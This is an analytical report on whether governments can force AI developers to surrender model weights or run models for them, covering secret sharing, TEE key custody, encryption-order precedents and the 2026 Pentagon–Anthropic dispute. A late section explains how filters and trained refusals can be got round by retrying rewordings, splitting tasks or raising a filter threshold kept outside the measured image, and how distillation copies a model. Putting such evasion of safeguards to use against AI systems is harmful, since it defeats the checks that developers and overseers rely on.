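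*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to make stolen layers harder to combine. The participants regularly change neighboring layers in ways that cancel out. Suppose two layers multiply their input by 3 and then by 4, for a total of 12. If the participants double the first number and halve the second, the total is still 6 × 2 = 12. Someone who stole the old 4 and later the new 6 would get 24. With real layers, the participants use random matrices instead of the factor of 2.

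In tests on models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 such changes did not affect performance and added negligible overhead. The researchers estimate that recovering the full model from layers stolen at different times would cost about as much as training it from scratch.

This method also works during training, so no participant ever needs to have the complete model. That makes it the most practical answer so far to the problem of the original copy. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed the idea for a commercial reason, which is that people who contribute computing power can charge for the model's use if nobody can extract it. A government that obtained every company's layers from the same moment could still assemble the complete model.

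### Ordering the parties to cooperate

Secret sharing lets a company that is ordered to hand over the weights truthfully say it can't, because its share alone contains no information about them. A government would also have to compel enough of the other parties to rebuild the model. In Dong and colleagues' system, any two of the three parties can do so. If the government has an independent 20% chance of compelling each party, it has about a 10% chance of getting at least two shares. With additive sharing that requires all three shares, the chance falls to 0.8%, but losing any one share would destroy the model unless someone kept a backup.

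The parties can also refresh their shares by adding a random number to one and subtracting it from another. The shares 600 and 446 might become 700 and 346, which still add up to 37 modulo 1009. A government that seized one share before the refresh and the other after it would have two numbers that don't add up to 37.

Parties that are under legal order at the same time have no such protection. If two companies each held one 64-bit share of every weight in Kimi K3, one could send its 22 terabytes of shares to the other over a 10-gigabit connection in about five hours. The other could then easily add the shares together to recover the weights. Most of these systems, including Ma and colleagues' and Dong and colleagues', also assume that parties are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the protocol even if they try to learn from what they see. A company under a legal order might not follow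 the protocol. Some systems can detect parties that cheat, with more overhead, but none can prevent a large enough group from pooling its shares to recover the weights.

Independent parties would also be hard to find. A key custodian needs a safe and a few experts, whereas a computing party for a frontier model needs a large data center. Few companies have one, and several of the largest are American, so the US government could order two or three of them to cooperate without help from abroad.

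Computing parties would have an important advantage over custodians. A custodian loses control once a TEE has the data key, but a computing party can stop the model at any time because it has to help compute every token. A government could therefore order the parties to keep running the model for it, rather than order them to combine their shares. If the system also hides prompts, the parties couldn't tell which requests came from the government. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of private computation can make abuse harder to detect.

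## What have governments been able to order encrypted services to do?

No court appears to have ruled on a government's demand for a model's weights. The closest precedents involve companies that encrypt other people's data. Governments have demanded an email company's private keys, new software for opening a locked phone, and continued access to cloud backups. The companies resisted each time, and the courts have not yet settled how far these powers go.

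### Lavabit's private keys

Lavabit was an American email company with more than 400,000 users, run by its sole owner, Ladar Levison. It encrypted paying subscribers' stored emails so that, in theory, only those subscribers could read them. It also used SSL, the forerunner of TLS, to encrypt traffic between users' computers and its servers. Lavabit held the private keys for SSL and used the same five for everyone, one for each mail protocol. Agee (2014) wrote for the federal appeals court in *In re: Under Seal* that anyone with such a key could read the traffic as it passed and impersonate the server.

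In June 2013, the FBI wanted metadata about one user, such as login times and whom the user wrote to. A magistrate judge issued an order under the Pen/Trap Statute, which lets the government record such data but not the content of messages. The statute also requires a provider to give the government the information and technical help it needs to install its monitoring device. Levison told agents he couldn't provide the data because the user had turned on encryption. But he also gave them the impression that he could decrypt it and was refusing because he didn't want to defeat his own system.

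Levison later offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it after 60 days, with daily updates for another $1,500. The government turned this down because it wanted the data in real time and couldn't check his work. On July 16, it obtained a warrant for the keys themselves under another law, the Stored Communications Act. Levison let the FBI install its device, but without the keys the device couldn't pick out the user's data from the encrypted traffic.

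Levison objected that handing over the keys would expose everyone who used his network. The trial judge considered the warrant narrow because the government would collect only one user's data, even though the keys would let it read everyone's. He gave Levison until August 2 to comply. Levison provided the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. On August 5, the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day until the FBI had usable keys. Levison provided them two days later and shut Lavabit down.

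On appeal, Levison argued that the Pen/Trap Statute required him to help attach the device but not to make it work. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because he had not raised it before the trial judge. In April 2014, it upheld the contempt finding without deciding whether the statute covers encryption keys. It didn't rule on the warrant either, since the Pen/Trap order was enough to support the finding. Lawfare's *Fourth Circuit Decision in Lavabit* called the decision "less than it seems". Levison had already handed over the keys after two days of fines, and winning the appeal could not have made them secret again.

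### The San Bernardino iPhone

In December 2015, a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work phone, an iPhone 5C owned by his employer, the county. The county agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after the tenth.

On February 16, 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections and let a computer enter the guesses. The phone needed about 80 milliseconds to test each one, so the FBI could have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 15 minutes. The software would work only on this phone, and Apple could keep it on its own premises.

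The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed. Prosecutors told the court they could have asked for Apple's source code and signing key instead, but had assumed Apple would like this even less. They offered handing over the code and key as an alternative and cited the Lavabit decision.

The order to Apple relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their work. In 1977, the Supreme Court used the Act to make a telephone company help install a monitoring device. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needed its help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met this test because it controlled the phone's software and could easily afford the work.

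Apple replied that the earlier case didn't allow a court to make a company write software that undermined its own security. It estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks. It also argued that code is speech, so the order would violate the First Amendment, and that prosecutors would soon want the same software for other phones.

Apple's other main argument was that Congress had already decided how much companies must help the government. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires telephone and internet carriers to build their networks so that the government can wiretap them. But a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communication unless it provided the encryption and "possesses the information necessary to decrypt the communication". CALEA also doesn't let law enforcement dictate a service's design or prohibit a feature,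 and it exempts information services from the wiretap requirement. Prosecutors answered that CALEA dealt with wiretaps and didn't limit the courts' power to order a company to help search a phone.

On March 21, the day before the hearing, the government reported that an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. A week later, it had the data and asked the judge to cancel the order. She therefore never had to decide the dispute, and Apple won no ruling that a court can't make a company write such software.

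A magistrate judge in New York, James Orenstein, had meanwhile ruled for Apple in a drug case. The phone in that case ran an older version of Apple's software, from which Apple could extract data without writing anything new, and prosecutors said it had done so for about 70 other phones. Orenstein still refused to order Apple to help. He concluded that the government wanted a power that Congress had considered and chosen not to grant, and that the 1977 test also favored Apple. The government appealed, then dropped the case in April after someone supplied the passcode.

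The two magistrates reached opposite conclusions, and neither decision binds other courts. Orenstein refused to make Apple do something it already knew how to do, while the California order would have made it write new software. A company can't safely assume from these cases that it must help whenever it is able to, or that it is excused if helping would require new software.

### Apple and the British notice

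Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, Britain's Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice if an independent judicial commissioner approves. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to comply with later warrants, but does not itself require it to hand over anyone's data. The obligations can include removing encryption applied by the company or on its behalf.

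The dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature for iCloud accounts. When it is on, users' own devices generate and store the keys to their backups, photos and other files, and Apple has no copy. Otherwise, Apple holds the keys to most of this data and can decrypt it in response to a warrant. In February 2025, after receiving a notice, Apple withdrew the feature from British users but kept it elsewhere. Martin considers this effective compliance.

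Withdrawing the feature in Britain may have been only partial compliance. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, press reports described the first notice as global. The withdrawal would not have let Apple read a protected account in France or the United States. Privacy International has an interest in the outcome, since it is one of four claimants in a related case against the notices.

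In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September, this time covering only British users. It is unclear whether "British users" means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance, dismissed Apple's original challenge because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a second challenge in July 2026.

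The British government tried to keep the existence of the dispute secret. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who heard the latest stage, write that it wanted the first hearing left off the tribunal's public list. They also quote a letter in which two members of the US Congress said Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General and the Vice President but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. A company under such a notice may therefore be unable to ask its own country's legislators for help.

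On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. She had argued that confirmation would damage national security. The judges found that the government had already authorized officials to brief newspapers about the notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also observed that anyone could learn whether the notice existed by asking Google's chatbot. *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (Administrative Court Blog, 2026) adds that the government produced no assessment showing that the tribunal's disclosures in 2025 had done any harm.

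This ruling was about secrecy, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The notice's contents remain secret. The judges expect to hold the main hearing in the first half of 2027. According to Stanciuc, Apple has five grounds of challenge, and the tribunal can decide two of them entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom. The other is whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers.

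A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. That is a fair description for accounts without Advanced Data Protection. But the feature had been available in Britain for about two years, and Apple had no such ability for users who had turned it on. For them, the government was in effect asking Apple to regain access it had given up.

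### Australia's limit and Britain's early warning

Australian law gives the government a similar power but restricts it. Under the *Telecommunications Act 1997*, as amended to March 2025, agencies can ask a provider to help voluntarily or order it to help. The Attorney-General can also order it to develop a new capability. But the government can't ask or order a provider to build a "systemic weakness" into its encryption or authentication, which explicitly includes building a new ability to decrypt. Nor can it stop a provider from fixing one.

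A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology, so the Australian government could not lawfully demand a master key to everyone's messages. The definition excludes a weakness that the provider introduces only into technology connected with a particular person, as long as this creates no material risk of exposing other people's secure information to an unauthorized third party. An order like the one in San Bernardino would test that boundary, because the software would have targeted one phone but Apple argued that creating it would endanger others.

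An Australian order also can't replace a warrant where the law requires one. The provider may publish how many notices it has received over a period of at least six months, without naming the agencies. That gives outsiders a little more information than Britain's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a notice exists.

In Britain, a 2024 amendment, now in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* of the 2016 Act, also lets the Home Secretary order an operator to give advance notice of specified changes to its service. The government said in its *Policy statement on draft regulations for the notification of proposed changes* (2024) that it wanted time to understand changes that could affect lawful access. It aimed the duty at operators for which lawful access is, or may become, of significant operational value.

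techUK's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill briefing*, from the technology industry's trade body, objected that the duty could infringe other countries' sovereignty and make Britain a less attractive place to offer services. The Home Office answered that the duty would not let the minister block a change. That is true of the notification duty by itself. But once the Home Secretary knows that a company plans to give up its keys, she can respond with a technical capability notice. Parliament also provided in 2024 that a company asking for a review of such a notice must not, in the meantime, make changes that would reduce its ability to help.

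### Could British law reach an AI service?

The British power applies to "telecommunications operators", which include anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the United Kingdom. Helping people create, manage or store communications sent over a network can count as such a service, and a communication can also be between a person and a thing. When someone in Leeds sends a prompt to ChatGPT, it travels over the internet to a server, which stores it and returns an answer. On a plain reading, the company running that service is a telecommunications operator, even if its servers are abroad. No tribunal appears to have ruled on this.

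The Home Secretary could therefore probably order an AI company to keep the ability to hand over users' conversations. Extending the power to weights is harder because a technical capability notice has to support warrants or other authorizations under the Act, and most of these concern communications or data about communications.

The most likely route to the weights is an equipment interference warrant, which authorizes hacking. It can cover communications and "any other information" on a device, and an operator must take reasonably practicable steps to help carry it out. The government could argue that weights on a developer's server count as such information. The developer would reply that Parliament created the power to investigate threats and crimes, not to acquire a company's product. The developer seems to have the better argument if the government merely wants a powerful model, but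 that argument would be weaker if the government suspected that someone had tampered with the model as part of an attack.

If the power covers model weights, shared custody of the key might not exempt a developer. The developer encrypts its own weights, and custodians who hold the key for it are arguably acting on its behalf. The Home Secretary has to consider whether compliance is technically feasible and what it would cost, so the developer's best argument would be that the custodians are abroad and can refuse.

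Australian law applies even more clearly to AI services. It covers anyone who provides an "electronic service" with at least one user in Australia, as well as companies that develop software for such a service. Electronic services include websites that let people access text or images, so an AI chat service easily qualifies. Orders must still serve purposes such as enforcing the criminal law or protecting national security.

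### What a developer could face

Governments have told encrypted services to hand over information they hold, to build tools they don't have, and to stay able to help. How these demands affect an AI developer depends on whether it can still access its own weights.

| Demand | Closest precedent | Developer that controls its keys | Developer locked out of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender what you hold | Lavabit | Can deliver the weights | Can deliver only ciphertext and any key shares it has |
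| Build what you lack | San Bernardino order | Needs little or no new software | Might have to write or approve software that exports the weights |
| Do not become unable | British notice to Apple | Might have to keep its access | Might have to keep access to its next model |

A developer that controls its keys is in much the same technical position as Levison. It has the secret, and daily fines could make it comply. Its legal position may be better, because the laws in the Lavabit case deal with communications, and model weights are not communications. Prosecutors could still seek weights as evidence of a crime, but a government that only wanted to use the model would need another power, possibly the Defense Production Act.

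Levison's strongest objection was that his keys would expose customers who had nothing to do with the investigation. The key to a developer's weights wouldn't by itself reveal anyone's prompts, so the developer would have to rely on other objections, such as the value of the model and the danger of a leak. It should raise all of them in the first court and ask that court to suspend the order during an appeal.

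If a government ordered a developer to build software that exports its weights from a TEE, it would need the company's approval of the software as well as its engineers, as with the iPhone, because the KMS releases the data key only to approved software. Apple estimated that the San Bernardino software would take 12 to 40 weeks of engineers' time. Adding an export function to a program that already has the decrypted weights should take much less, so a developer would find it harder to object that the order was too burdensome.

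The government could also write the export software itself and order the developer only to approve it. Prosecutors proposed something similar when they offered to take Apple's source code and signing key. The developer could no longer object that the order forced its engineers to write code, though it could still argue that approving the software was compelled speech. Orenstein's reasoning would help the developer more, because he doubted that the All Writs Act authorized such orders at all.

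Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses might protect a developer that had already locked itself out, since regaining access could require a new ability to decrypt. But the developer would have to show that a change to its own system affected a whole class of technology. A developer that still had its key could already decrypt, so the government wouldn't need it to build anything.

The third demand is the most serious threat to a developer that plans to give up its own access to its weights. In the United States, CALEA does not let law enforcement prohibit such a design, and its exemption for information services probably frees AI developers from its wiretap requirements. A developer could therefore destroy its recovery keys or give custodians control of them before receiving an order, unless another law or a duty to preserve evidence prevented it. In Britain, the government might have advance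 notice of the plan and could order the developer to keep its access.

A developer also couldn't copy Apple's response. Apple could withdraw Advanced Data Protection in one country because each customer's data has its own keys, so it could hold the keys to a British account without holding the keys to a French one. A developer normally serves customers in many countries with the same weights. If it kept access to them for Britain, it would have that access everywhere, and a court in any country where it operates could order it to use it. It would have to train a separate model for Britain, stop serving British users, or give up on locking itself out. Even leaving the British market might not be enough, because the Act allows the Home Secretary to give notices to companies abroad. Apple's challenge to the power's reach outside the United Kingdom may help decide how much one country can control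 a design that protects users elsewhere.

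## Can a government have the model run for it without taking the weights?

A government can order a developer to run a model for it, and the developer can comply without the weights leaving its machines. The government can also order changes to the model or restrict who else may use it. In 2026, the US government threatened to compel Anthropic to provide its services and later made the company withdraw two models. There is no public sign that the government demanded the weights.

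### Why encryption doesn't help

Suppose a ministry wants summaries of a million intercepted emails. Its computers send each email to the developer's service over an encrypted connection. Inside the TEE, the approved software decrypts the email, runs it through the model and returns an encrypted summary. A shop summarizing customer complaints would use the service the same way. The KMS released the data key when the machine started, so the ministry's requests need no new approval from the KMS or the custodians.

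If each summary is 100 tokens long, the job requires 100 million tokens. A group of machines generating 10,000 tokens per second in total would finish in under three hours.

TEEs, gated keys and custodians control where the weights can go, but the ministry only wants the model's answers, which the service is built to provide. Encryption can even help the ministry, because if the service hides prompts from the developer's staff, they can't see that the emails came from a wiretap. The developer could refuse to open an account for the ministry, but a court could penalize it for refusing.

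### What a government gains from each kind of control

| What the government gets | What it can do | What it still needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Run, copy or retrain the model in secret, for as long as it likes | Nothing for this version, but it has to come back for the next one |
| Unrestricted queries | Get answers to anything the model is willing to answer | Machines, staff and continued service |
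| An altered model | Get answers the original would refuse, or change what other users receive | Engineers to make the change |
| Control over access | Delay the model or deny it to other users | Obedience to the restriction |

A government is often better off sending queries to the developer's model than taking the weights. If it took the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3, it would need about eight B300s for each copy and people who knew how to run it, and its copy would soon be out of date. By sending queries, it can use the developer's machines and the newest version. An agency would prefer the weights if it wanted to hide its requests from the developer, train away the model's refusals or make sure nobody could cut off its access.

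Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 contracting guide under which the Pentagon seeks the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor's help. The Pentagon would find it hard to use those rights on a language model if it didn't have the weights.

A model retrained for one agency affects only the people that agency uses it on. Forcing the developer to change the model it serves to everyone would be more dangerous, because the government could then slant the answers that millions of people receive.

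### Copying a model through its answers

Unrestricted queries can also give a government a rough substitute for the weights. It can send the model a large number of prompts, record the answers and train a second model to imitate them, which is called distillation. For each token, the training tries to reduce

loss = −Σ p(token) × ln q(token)

where p is the probability that the original model gives a token, q is the probability that the copy gives it, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose the original answers a question "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. A copy that gives each answer 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to its minimum, 0.61, when the copy also gives 0.7 and 0.3. Many services return only the chosen word and not the probabilities, so the copy has to learn the 70–30 split from many examples.

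A copy made this way gives similar answers but has different weights from the original. A researcher who can see a layer's activations can calculate that layer's weights, but a customer sees only the text the model produces after all its layers have run.

Distillation can be cheap. In 2023, a Stanford team trained a 7-billion-weight model from Meta on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as the OpenAI model did but was more prone to make up facts.

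Imitating a frontier model across its full range would take far more examples, because the copy learns mainly from what the prompts cover. It can also pick up the original's mistakes and refusals. The copy has to start from a capable model, although a government could download one, such as Kimi K3. A government that can order its own developers to answer queries indefinitely has little need for such a copy. Distillation is more useful to a foreign government, which can buy access but may lose it at any time.

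### The Pentagon's ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the undisputed history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers. They allowed, for example, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million with those limits in place.

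That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

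On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei did not, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

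### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private companies for national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that its force depends on what the government demands. He is a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but he finds serious arguments on both sides.

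The government's legal case is strongest when it asks for priority access to an existing product. The Act lets it put its orders ahead of other customers', so Anthropic would have to process the government's prompts before theirs. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software. A ministry that only wanted emails summarized, and accepted the developer's usual terms, might need no other power.

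A demand for the same model on different terms is harder to judge. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same product, with the same weights. It could also rely on the Act's allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of its service, that it never sells Claude without them, and that the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand a new product. The regulations allow a company to reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

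Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording arguably favors the government, although the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The facts in Lin's order also help the government. Anthropic had already negotiated special terms for the Pentagon, and the two remaining limits existed only in the contract, so removing them would not have required changing the model.

Retraining Claude to remove its safeguards would look much more like making a new product. The government could cite the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item. But courts are skeptical when an agency finds a vast power in ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone partly because Congress had not authorized it. The government would have a stronger case here than it had against Apple, because this Act expressly allows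 compulsion. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if a developer's training decisions count as speech, which the courts have not settled.

Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. A suspension would help more if the order was to answer queries than if it was to hand over the weights. If the court suspended the order after three days, the government would keep three days of answers but get no more, whereas it would already have the whole model if the company had handed over the weights.

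As of February, Congress had extended the Act only through September 2026, so a new order would depend on another renewal. But a threat can get a company to comply even if the law behind it is uncertain. Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

### From threat to exclusion

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The designation became formal on March 3. No Defense Production Act order has become public.

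The government still wanted Claude while it moved to other suppliers. Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

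Rozenshtein observed that it is hard to see how one company could be both a danger to the military's systems and so essential that the government must compel it to serve them. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation would not last, and they were half right.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the other law. The court gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

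### Early access and export controls

In June, Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether developers could also share those models with foreign governments. They also couldn't tell whether "access" meant sending prompts or something closer to having the weights.

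On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The description seems fair, because a developer that has seen the government remove a competitor's models for 19 days has a strong reason to treat a voluntary request as compulsory. Anthropic kept its weights throughout, but neither encryption nor custodians could have helped it, because they can only prevent copying and can't give a developer permission to sell its model.

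### Who can switch off a model on government systems?

The Pentagon justified the designation largely with a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He also cited questions that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

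Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, report that Anthropic denied having such control, telling the D.C. Circuit in April that it loses access to the model once the Pentagon deploys it. Lin found this undisputed. After Anthropic supplies Claude to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it can't access the model, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. A deployed model also doesn't change by itself. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it, and the cloud companies and the Pentagon test the replacement before approving it.

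Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. So only the Pentagon and its contractors can stop the deployed model, while Anthropic can influence only the versions it trains in future.

A cloud company or contractor probably controls any keys that these machines need, because Anthropic can't shut the model down. If each machine had to get its data key from Anthropic's KMS when it started, Anthropic could shut the model down by refusing the next request. Anthropic may therefore have less control over copies of its weights on government systems than over those on its commercial ones. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon could copy the weights.

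### Two courts disagree

By the summer, the government had largely dropped the backdoor claim. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but said it couldn't trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models. It feared Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a model before delivering it.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Congress had passed the law at issue after becoming concerned about attacks on military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

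Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organization, the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), is a conservative think tank, and he filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case.

That case depended on a broader law from 2018. At the May hearing, the Pentagon's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas suggested setting aside the worry about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude instead of declaring the company a risk, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical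 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court reasoned that the 2018 law applies to "any person", not just adversaries, who might "manipulate" a product and so stop it from working for the government. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions that remain "trapped in amber". Katsas held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he accepted that Anthropic had good intentions.

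Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deliberate and deceptive subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

Since the two laws define the risk differently, one designation can be lawful and the other unlawful. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025 without suffering for it, so its refusal of the contract term must have been the cause. Lin reasoned that Anthropic's restrictions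 had been in place for the same two years while the Pentagon praised its work, so the public criticism must have prompted the designation.

Katsas's timeline explains why the Pentagon ended the relationship, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin's account fits his attempt better.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the company's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three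 major cases since 2018.

If the ruling stands, some designs for resisting compelled operation will carry a new risk. Software that shuts down unless custodians renew their approval every day would contain a real kill switch, which Claude Gov lacks. A developer that used such software on military systems would give the Pentagon a much stronger case than it had against Anthropic.

### Has anyone ordered a developer to hand over weights?

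No such order is publicly known. The closest US measure is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, which used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. It did not make them hand over the weights.

The Pentagon's public demands in 2026 were about how it could use Claude. It already had a running copy that Anthropic could not switch off, so taking the weights would have added little to its daily work. With the weights, it could have retrained the model without Anthropic, but it would still have needed Anthropic or another developer to supply the next generation.

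### Can technical limits restrain a government's use?

A developer can build a filter into the software that runs in the TEE. The filter scores each prompt for risk and follows a rule such as

block the prompt if risk(prompt) > 0.9

Custodians approve the image that contains this rule. To remove the filter at the government's request, the developer needs a new image, which the custodians can refuse to approve. They therefore have a say over any request that the filter blocks.

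The limit of 0.9 has to be part of the measured image. If the software reads it from a separate settings file, an engineer can raise it to 1, so that the filter blocks nothing, without changing the measurement. Any list of trusted customers who can bypass the filter has to be in the image for the same reason. A filter also can't recognize most uses that a developer might object to. An intercepted email looks like any other email, and a summary of it carries no obvious risk.

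Refusals that a developer trains into the model are harder to switch off, because they are part of the weights. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. A contract that allows all lawful uses would not have prevented those refusals.

But refusals are not perfectly consistent. If a model refused a request 95% of the time and an agency tried 20 different wordings, the chance of at least one answer would be

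1 − (0.95)²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the attempts were independent. The agency could also divide a task into harmless-looking parts. A determined user with unlimited attempts will often get through, and one with the weights can train the refusals away.

Rate limits work better against bulk use. Distillation might plausibly take ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total. The government could generate them in 12 days at 10,000 tokens per second, but would need more than three years at 100 per second. The million email summaries would still take only 12 days at the slower rate, so a limit strict enough to prevent mass surveillance would make the service useless to many businesses.

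A limit built into the image applies to each machine separately, so the government could get around it by ordering the developer to start a hundred machines. Custodians could prevent this by approving the image for a fixed number of machines. The developer would then need their approval to add machines whenever its business grew, and the government could still get most of the existing capacity by ordering the developer to give it priority.

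Logs can help a court or an auditor find out later what a government did, though they can't stop a query. It is hard to decide who should keep them. On Claude Gov, the developer can't see the prompts or the risk scores, so the government and its contractors hold any record. On a commercial service, the developer could keep the logs, but a secrecy order might stop it from showing them to anyone. A public log of key releases would not show these queries, because querying a running machine doesn't release any keys.

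The TEE could instead publish the number of tokens it produces each day for government accounts, without revealing any prompts. The developer couldn't falsify the count without changing the image, but a government could order the developer to register the ministry as an ordinary customer, which would keep the ministry's tokens out of the count.

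## Should a developer be able to refuse its own government?

A developer can refuse its government in different ways. Apple used its legal right to ask a court to cancel the San Bernardino order. Levison had Lavabit's keys and withheld them until the fines began. Signal built a service that can't produce messages, whatever a court decides. A design that makes compliance impossible blocks lawful orders as well as unlawful ones, so it needs a stronger justification.

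The arguments below support a firm right for developers to contest government orders, along with technical delays that give a court time to act. They offer much less support for a lock that nobody can open.

### A check on a leader seizing power

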